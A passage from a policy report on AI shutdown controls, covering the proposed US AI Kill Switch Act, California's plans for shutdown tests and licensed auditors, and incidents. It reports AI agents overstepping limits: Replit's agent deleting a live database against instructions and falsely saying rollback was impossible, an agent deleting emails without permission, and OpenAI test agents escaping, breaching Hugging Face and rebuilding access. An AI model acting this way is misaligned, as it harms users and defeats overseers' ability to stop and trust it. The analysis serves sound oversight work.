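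Levy and Perl take aviation as their model because it requires functions such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. They add that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the industry's standard, DO-178. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of that record, because a wrong assumption about pilots made its failure target too lenient. A target set by an authority could also be based on a wrong assumption.

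The objection is still convincing for stop buttons. Proportionality is a good reason not to impose one stopping time on every product, but it doesn't justify letting providers withhold their own figures. Providers already have to declare accuracy. If they also had to declare how long their system takes to reach a safe state, and under what load they measured it, buyers and authorities would have a figure to test.

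The Commission could require outside assessment without a new law. VDE explains that Article 43 allows it to extend assessment by notified bodies to other critical areas where providers have not applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to do the work. It can also add dispatch and infrastructure systems to the list of system types that notified bodies are authorised to assess.

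## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

The EU AI Act applies to many kinds of product but rarely requires an outside check of their stop buttons. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, would cover only the largest AI models. It would let the government order a shutdown and fine a company that doesn't comply up to $20 million a day. Companies would have to be able to stop their models, but they wouldn't have to prove it before an emergency.

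### Which companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate a *covered technology* or a system that incorporates one, offer it to others (for instance through an API), and, together with their affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

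These thresholds exempt small firms but leave gaps. A new company with a dangerous first model would have no obligations until the year after it had earned the $500 million. As cloud prices fall, a model that needs the same amount of computing could fall below the threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would therefore update both definitions every year. Among other things, it would have to consider how a company makes its model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) available. A company that has published its weights cannot shut down other people's copies.

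The maker of the ambulance dispatch product would almost certainly earn too little for the Act to cover it. But if the product ran on a covered model, an order to the model's developer could still switch off the ranking.

### What they must be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop *inference*, the running of a trained model to produce outputs;
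- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government considers a risk;
- shut down the technology.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting down a model differs from stopping its inference. Shutting down might also include halting training or switching off the machines, but a tester would need to know whether it does.

CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. The sponsors' summary presents throttling as something every covered company must be able to do, but in the bill it is only one of these optional measures. They would affect the ambulance control room in different ways:

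| Measure | Possible effect on the dispatch product |
|---|---|
| Slowing the model or limiting access or computing power | Rankings arrive late, perhaps after the dispatcher has already decided. |
| Disabling or restricting one capability | The model can no longer use other software, so it loses the ambulances' positions. |
| Suspending the model | Rankings stop for now. |
| Shutting the model down | Rankings stop, and the maker has to find another model. |
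| Moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | Rankings continue, but may differ from what dispatchers are used to. |

The last measure is the most useful for people who depend on a model, and the hardest to arrange at short notice. An earlier version may share the fault that prompted the shutdown, and the dispatch product may never have run on it. The bill also does not specify who must prepare the backup. The developer cannot know what a control room needs, and the bill does not cover the dispatch company.

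### What happens after an order

The government's emergency power would work as follows:

1. *Finding.* The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. *Order.* The Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four actions it must be capable of.
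3. *Records and notice.* As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the automatic records of its operation. Where practicable, it tells operators and users about the order and how it might affect them.
4. *Confirmation.* The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
5. *Verification.* CISA checks this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
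6. *Appeal.* The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The Secretary must also report each order to Congress.

This sequence sets no time limit for the shutdown itself. The government may also learn of an incident late, because companies have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, whereas Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes. Notice to users could be slow too, since the model's developer may not know which control rooms use a product built on its model.

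The bill also has no rule for switching the model back on, though such rules exist for factory stops and trading algorithms. Apart from the appeal, it doesn't say how an order ends or what the company must fix first.

A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, and one that violates other parts of the law faces up to $2 million a day. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine could be about 14 times that revenue. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in yearly revenue from its model takes in over $20 million a day, so the fine alone might cost it less than the shutdown. The government could also take such a company to court.

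### No test before the emergency

CISA would verify compliance with an order after the company confirms that it has carried it out. The bill provides for no certificate and no prior test or drill, so the government may find out during an emergency that the switch doesn't work. CISA would have to publish standards for shutting down a model, but they would be voluntary and due 90 days after the binding rule.

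CISA might be able to fill part of this gap itself. Its rule could define what it means to "maintain" a capability, perhaps by requiring regular trials, and it could use its power to demand documents to obtain a company's own test results. But a company could object that Congress asked for a capability, not tests, and the bill doesn't settle the point.

Another clause reduces the incentive to test voluntarily. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to repair faults promptly instead of hiding them. But because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that has never tried its kill switch is no worse off than one that tests it every month. Read literally, the clause could excuse a company whose switch fails during a real order, as long as the company repairs it within 30 days.

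The bill excludes "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment, from the definition of a covered incident. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise trigger a government order by staging a realistic exercise. However, the duty to report incidents uses the same definition, so a company wouldn't have to report that its model sabotaged its own shutdown in a test, even though that result would be among the best available evidence that the switch might fail.

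### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The closest thing to a real trial came before the bill existed. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order under export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to find security weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

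The order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The department lifted the controls later in June, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Little public information exists on what users used instead. The order applied to only two models, so many users could presumably switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. Switching is easy for somebody who uses a model to draft letters, but much harder for a company that has built and tested a medical product on one particular model. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to plan for such a shutdown, and the June withdrawal supports that advice.

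The episode showed that Anthropic could cut off all users but not only the group the government had named. The bill would require companies to suspend individual accounts, users and patterns of use, but this doesn't guarantee that they could apply any criterion an order might contain. EU trading rules handle this better by requiring firms to know in advance which client is behind each trading order. An assessor could similarly ask an AI company which groups of users it can cut off separately, and have it demonstrate this on test accounts.

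The withdrawal also didn't test the hardest cases. Neither model was resisting, and ending customers' access doesn't stop a model that the company is running on its own servers. Public accounts don't give the time between the order and either model's last answer.

### The sponsors' case

Lieu and Moran argue that no law currently requires developers to be able to intervene when a powerful model behaves dangerously. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the June withdrawal and a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another AI company. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. The poll doesn't show whether voters favour this bill's way of doing it.

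The June withdrawal is the sponsors' better argument. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down. In an article that Small Wars Journal summarises, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. The realistic alternative to the bill may therefore be shutdown orders with fewer safeguards. The bill would at least require a formal finding and a report to Congress, and it would let the company challenge an order in court. But it wouldn't repeal the export controls, so a future government could presumably still use them instead.

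Some supporters make a commercial argument. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes. He expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers from those that can't. But customers would need a way to tell the two apart, which the bill doesn't provide. It also exempts from public-records laws the non-public information that companies give the government. A certificate could show customers whether a switch had passed a test without revealing how it works.

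### Who decides, what stops and when

The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers the three questions that Klaassen and Frazier raise: who uses the switch, what it shuts off and when.

The bill is fairly clear about who decides when to use a kill switch. The company can use its own switch at any time, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can order it to. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide. No judge has to approve an order first, and the first appeal goes back to the official who issued it. An administration could use the power against a company it dislikes, and a week or two without its main product could do lasting damage even if the company later won in court. If the decision were left to companies, they might wait too long because stopping a model loses them revenue.

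The bill is less clear about what an order would stop. The duties fall on companies that operate and sell large models. A cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model might also be covered if it earned enough from it, but one that only rents out the machines would probably not be. The bill thus deals mainly with the model and access to it, among the levels at which Feldgoise and colleagues place possible kill switches. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly, and they criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide instead of on implementation. That criticism is a little harsh on this bill, which lists the actions a company must be able to take, but it is right about testing, because a clear chain of command is of little use if the switch fails.

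The weakest answer concerns when a shutdown is justified. A covered incident is any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

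The last item has no minimum level of harm, so an AI agent that deletes a few files while pursuing a goal nobody gave it could qualify, although the response would have to be proportionate. But the definition covers only incidents that have already occurred, so the Secretary couldn't issue an order based on a warning alone.

The bill might not have applied to the two events its sponsors cite. The June problem, that people could get around a model's safeguards, doesn't clearly match any item on the list. The July incident began in a test, and the definition excludes structured testing, though the government could argue that a model that has escaped is no longer being tested.

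Others reject a mandatory switch altogether. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science-fiction scenarios, such as an AI system that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A kill switch has to withstand this kind of lockout, because a system that can change the password the switch depends on can prevent the company from using it. A tester could simulate this by changing the password and seeing whether staff can still stop the model.

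### Rival bills and their prospects

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

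The thresholds in the Lieu and Moran bill would exclude most medical software companies, which largely resolves Paul's question. But his concern still applies if the prescription software depends on a large model that the government shuts down. The doctor then needs a fallback, whether or not the law required the software to have its own switch.

On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. It would require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to Targeted News Service. As their sponsors describe them, both bills share the main weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act, because installing a switch doesn't prove that it works. Kennedy's bill also doesn't include a power to order a shutdown, so a company might never have to show the government that its switch works, even in an emergency.

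Two other proposals come closer to providing the missing test. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which McEachran dates to 15 September, would have the standards agency NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents. A test laboratory could use these standards, though the bill would not itself create a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would run the programme. If its tests included a shutdown, someone outside the company would check whether the switch worked before customers depended on the model.

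None of these bills looked close to passing in the autumn. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill that year, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that there was almost no chance left to act before the November elections. Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader law that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

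Searches in early December 2026 found no report of a later vote on the Lieu, Kennedy or Kean bills. Any of the three that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

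## California's plan for shutdown tests and licensed auditors

California is considering a shutdown test, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not include. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations to require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and to license the auditors who assess them. None of this was law in early December, though Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two preparatory laws on AI auditors in September. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement.

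### The shutdown duty of 2024

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million, and to some expensive adaptations of existing models. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a *full shutdown* promptly. That meant stopping:

- the training of the model;
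- the model itself, if the developer controls it;
- all copies and adapted versions that the developer controls.

The definition included training, whereas the federal bill leaves open whether training is covered. Developers would also have had to describe in detail when they would shut a model down, and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. An ambulance control room would probably have counted as critical infrastructure if the developer knew that it depended on the model.

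The shutdown duty was one of the more divisive parts of SB 1047. It covered only what the developer controlled, so a full shutdown could have left other people's copies of a model running. If the duty had extended to those copies, developers could hardly have published a model's weights at all. A certificate based on this definition of full shutdown would have to make clear to buyers that other people's copies might keep running.

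The bill would also have required a second shutdown control, held by operators of large computing clusters. They would have needed the ability to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The smallest such cluster could perform 10^20 calculations a second, so it would need at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to train one. Running a finished model takes far less computing, so somebody running a published model on a few rented machines would have escaped this rule too.

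From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and reported on the developer's compliance, including any failures. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and given the full version to the state's attorney general on request. An auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules could have been fined.

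The audit would have covered the developer's switch but not the data centre's, because the data centre operator's duties were in a separate section of the bill. The bill also did not require a trial shutdown, so an auditor might have accepted a convincing written plan as evidence unless the state's audit regulations had required more.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill targeted all large models regardless of their risk, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. This objection concerns which models to cover and does not show that a shutdown duty is a bad idea for dangerous models. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, kept published safety plans and incident reporting, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises, but dropped the shutdown duty and the yearly audit.

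### Two laws about auditors

By July 2026 California's legislators had put independent audits into several AI bills, but none had become law with the requirement intact. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a possible explanation from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that the field lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. This is a fair point, but it can delay audits indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors for work that no law requires.

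SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, supplies part of that framework by providing for *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having proven expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying methods for assessing them. The agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

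The law does not mention shutdowns. An IVO could offer to test a kill switch, but applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the same organisation could set the requirement, run the test and judge the result.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards at two levels, a legal minimum and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but it does not require California to write a standard that a kill switch could pass or fail.

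No company has to hire an IVO, but the law offers a small incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. California's attorney general filed such a lawsuit against OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

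The second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Registration differs from designation as an IVO, which is meant to show particular expertise in assessing risk.

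Newsom then brought the work forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 presumably does too, since this is the usual date for California laws signed in 2026. |
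| 1 May 2027 | Deadline for the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs. SB 813 itself allows until 1 January 2028. |
| 1 December 2027 | Deadline for the agency to finish preparing what is almost certainly the AB 1405 register, and to begin the next stage. |

The order gives only a section number for the December deadline, but the Governor's office says the order sped up both laws.

### From the order to the recommendations

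In the same order, Newsom asked the agency for advice on requiring a kill switch for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. An IVO would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. This is close to certifying emergency controls, and "ongoing" suggests repeated checks, like the proof tests of a shutdown valve. Newsom also asked about stationing IVOs inside the companies' laboratories, having them verify the safety documents that companies file, and making companies report more kinds of loss of control.

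The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes well beyond SB 53 and in some respects beyond the bill that Newsom vetoed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required | Required of large developers, who must demonstrate it |
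| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance | Not required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| State power to order a shutdown | Only by going to court | None | Yes, in an emergency |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 48 hours |

The report would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

The state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The company would therefore normally act first, which makes sense because its engineers are likely to notice a fault before an official does. But if the company is willing to stop the model and its switch fails, a state order adds little, because the same people would press the same switch. Only the demonstration could reveal that weakness beforehand.

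The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers but require the shutdown demonstration only from developers of large systems. The maker of the ambulance dispatch product would have to follow the baseline standards, but its stop button would probably remain untested. If the product ran on a large company's model, the demonstration would show that that company could cut off the ranking, but not that the control room could carry on without it.

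### What a demonstration would have to show

A shutdown demonstration can prove very little if the company chooses the model, the time and the conditions. For example, an engineer could shut down one idle copy of a model during a quiet period while an auditor watched, and the company could truthfully report that its switch had worked.

The Governor of California describes the requirement as "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down models, but does not specify a time limit, a frequency or what "verified" means. An auditor might verify a protocol by reading it, interviewing the staff responsible for it, or having them carry it out. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praises the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authorities, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Clear authority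 helps officials decide who may order a shutdown, but auditors also need criteria for a successful one.

A future bill would have to settle at least four points:

- *What must stop.* The bill would have to say whether this includes copies that the company runs internally, for instance to write code or help with research.
- *How long it may take.* The clock could start when an official sends an order, when an engineer receives it or when somebody uses the switch. Each gives a different result for the same shutdown.
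- *Who picks the conditions.* An unannounced trial at night would test whether the people with authority are reachable, which a scheduled one would not.
- *When to repeat it.* A demonstration after every change would catch more than a yearly one, but the company might have to stage several a month.

A full shutdown is also hard to test, because a company can hardly switch off a model with millions of users to satisfy an auditor. Stopping one data centre would affect fewer people but wouldn't show that the company can stop them all. The company could instead test a full shutdown on a model it is about to retire. Customers will already have been told to stop using it, and the auditor could check whether every copy stops. The result would be less informative about the company's newest model if that model ran on different machines or had a different login system.

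### Auditors' dependence on AI companies

Auditors say they find it hard to stay independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them, Lost Coast Outpost reports. Even without a bribe or a threat, an auditor may soften a sentence in a report because it hopes to be invited back.

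METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face shows another kind of dependence. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that OpenAI influenced the findings, but a nonprofit that needs a gift of that size to investigate the giver may be unable to undertake the next investigation without one.

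Under SB 813, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from a company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an applicant can keep financial relationships from affecting its judgment. Those relationships could include free credits, although the law does not mention them.

Under the payment rule, a company can still choose a different auditor the next year. An IVO with four clients of equal size is sure of its fee for each report, but a quarter of its future income may depend on whether the client liked the report. There are few frontier developers, so a lost client would be hard to replace. Losing its designation would be worse for the IVO, and that threat should discourage plainly false reports, but it is less likely to deter an IVO from choosing an easy test.

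The November report recommends licensing IVOs and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. It also suggests the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who assesses them. Assignment more directly addresses the pressure that Saurous describes than licensing does, because an auditor could write a critical report without losing its next assignment from that company.

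If the state assigned auditors, officials would need to know which auditors understand which systems, and an auditor could start trying to please the agency that hands out the work. A state that had just ordered a controversial shutdown, for example, might prefer an auditor likely to find the model dangerous. The state could reduce this risk by publishing its reasons for each assignment or by choosing at random among qualified auditors.

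Companies would still control auditors' access to information. To check a shutdown, an auditor must know where every copy of the model is running, and the developer may be the only one with a complete list. SB 1047 would have given auditors a right to the documents they needed, but SB 813 gives IVOs no such right, so they have to negotiate access with each client. Access may matter more than money when testing a kill switch, because watching a shutdown should take much less computing than investigating months of activity by AI agents.

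Auditors placed inside the laboratories, as Newsom's order suggested, would more easily notice a missing server or an outdated contact list. But auditors who work in the same office as engineers for years may adopt their assumptions. The FAA's closeness to Boeing had a similar effect, according to congressional staff. Rotating the auditors regularly would help if there were enough of them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment in California. It discloses that, since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The field is still small, and such moves spread scarce expertise, but they also mean that an auditor may be assessing a future employer. SB 813's rules on conflicts of interest let the agency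 decide how to handle this.

### Responses and the way to a law

Anthropic welcomed the November report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. In June, the company had proposed requiring developers of advanced models to use outside evaluators with no financial interest in them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Anthropic suggested licensing the evaluators and paying them from government money or a shared fund. Evaluators would also be largely free to publish their concerns. A shared fund would make evaluators less dependent on any single company, but they might still depend on the industry that pays into it.

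Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly supported an Illinois bill that requires large developers to have yearly outside audits. Their support suggests that at least two leading companies can accept compulsory audits. It is not evidence that they would accept a surprise shutdown, because the bill largely follows SB 53 and its auditors mainly check compliance and internal controls.

Business groups were more sceptical of the earlier California bills. The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to be professionally certified, bound by confidentiality and held to clear standards, with consequences for misconduct. The November plan for licences would meet part of that demand. The groups also doubted that there were enough competent auditors. That concern is harder to address, and compulsory testing at every stage of a model's development would require many more auditors.

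The Governor's office collected favourable reactions, including one from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI. According to Newsroom America, AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers rather than wait for the ordinary process. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, said companies should not grade their own safety and promised to work quickly with legislators on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

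Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December, so in early December no bill existed to put the recommendations into effect. Congress could also override a California law, as Senate negotiators were proposing in the autumn. Even if neither Congress nor the industry blocks the plan, the agency has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for IVOs. A shutdown duty passed early that year could therefore take effect before the state had designated anyone to check compliance.

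## Stopping AI agents, and the private certificates offered for them

California has not yet licensed anyone to check a kill switch, but companies can already buy private certificates for AI agents. An *AI agent* is a system that acts through software tools or accounts rather than only giving answers. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes agents that browse the web, write and run code, and make purchasing decisions, often with minimal human oversight. The best-known certificate requires outside tests of what agents do with their tools, but none of its published requirements is specifically about shutting an agent down.

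### What a stop has to reach

Closing the window is usually enough to stop a chatbot, which only answers, but an agent can keep working with nobody watching. It holds *credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, which stay valid after it stops, and it can start other programs that keep running without it. It may also run on the user's own computer, where the company that made it might have no way to stop it.

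An agent often works in several steps, and stopping it between steps can do harm. Suppose the ambulance dispatch product became an agent that redirects crews by itself. To send a crew to a more urgent call, it first takes that crew off its current call. If someone stops the agent before it finds another crew for the first caller, that caller has no ambulance, and the dispatchers may not know.

A full stop must therefore reach:

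- every running copy of the agent;
- the programs, scheduled jobs and other agents it has started;
- its credentials, including any it has created or copied;
- actions that other systems have accepted but not yet carried out, such as payments in a queue;
- accounts, keys and notes it has left behind that another agent could use;
- half-finished tasks, which a person has to complete or undo.

Revoking an agent's credentials works even if nobody can get to the machine the agent runs on, because the bank or email provider stops accepting the agent's commands. But it fails if the agent has created a second account that nobody knows about.

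### The Replit database

In July 2025 an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, who was using the agent to build software. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

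By the time Lemkin found out, the deletion was complete. A kill switch is of little use against a single destructive command like this. The only protection is to deny the agent permission to run it, or to be able to undo it.

Replit has a *rollback* function that returns a project to an earlier state and, according to a description quoted by The Stack, also reverses database changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible in this case. LatestLY reports that Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. A user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on the data, so recovery instructions should come from somewhere other than the agent that caused the damage.

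Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and building a "planning-only" mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it protects live data even when the agent disregards an instruction. The planning-only mode is a degraded mode, and it is reliable only if the software around the model blocks changes, since the agent had already disregarded an instruction not to make any.

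### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her Mac mini. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway, TechBriefly (2026) reports.

Yue noticed this herself and sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. She had to run to the Mac mini and end the program there. If she had been on a train, the agent might have finished before she could reach the computer.

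Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted and Goldman (2026) reports that the entire inbox was, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. It is unclear whether Yue recovered any deleted emails.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait during *context compaction*, in which an agent shortens the record of its earlier work to make room for more. The instruction was only in that record, and no software setting enforced it. Her commands from the phone also depended on the model to act on them. Ending the program worked because it did not require the model to read or obey anything. Withdrawing the agent's access at her email provider might have worked too, and she could perhaps have done that from her phone.

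The agent had behaved well for weeks in a smaller test inbox, which may never have held enough email to trigger compaction. A tester should therefore give an agent as much material as it will handle in real use before trying to stop it.

### OpenAI's test models

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite this incident. Both companies had to stop the agents, and Hugging Face did so first.

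Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security signals, flagged the intrusion after linking several of them, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the whole intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July.

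Hugging Face then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered any public models. However, the agents had downloaded four private collections of its code, which no kill switch could retrieve.

Hugging Face also needed a fallback for its own investigation. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran a model with published weights on its own machines instead. An emergency plan that relies on an AI service should include a check that the service will accept the kind of data a real emergency would produce.

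OpenAI did not connect its own models with the break-in until 20 July. The dates and times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date (UTC) | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that they need not stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
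| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the use of internal accounts. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test runs. |
| 20 July | Staff block the test completely and remove accounts that the agents had created. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. |
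| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version from that family, which they had found in the meantime. |

The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI an early chance to stop the run, and stopping it would only have delayed a test. A working switch would not have helped, because the people on call saw no need to use one. In late May, some other staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was.

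On 19 July, the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later.

After ending the runs, staff removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and shut down six groups of programs that agents had started. Leftovers like these are dangerous even after the agents that made them stop running. On 19 July, a different model in a separate test had found key material from the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

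OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family, but staff found another version after 23 July, which shows that a list of versions to shut down can be incomplete. OpenAI did not shut down the last known member until ten days after the alert. An outside auditor who had accepted the 23 July report would have certified an incomplete stop.

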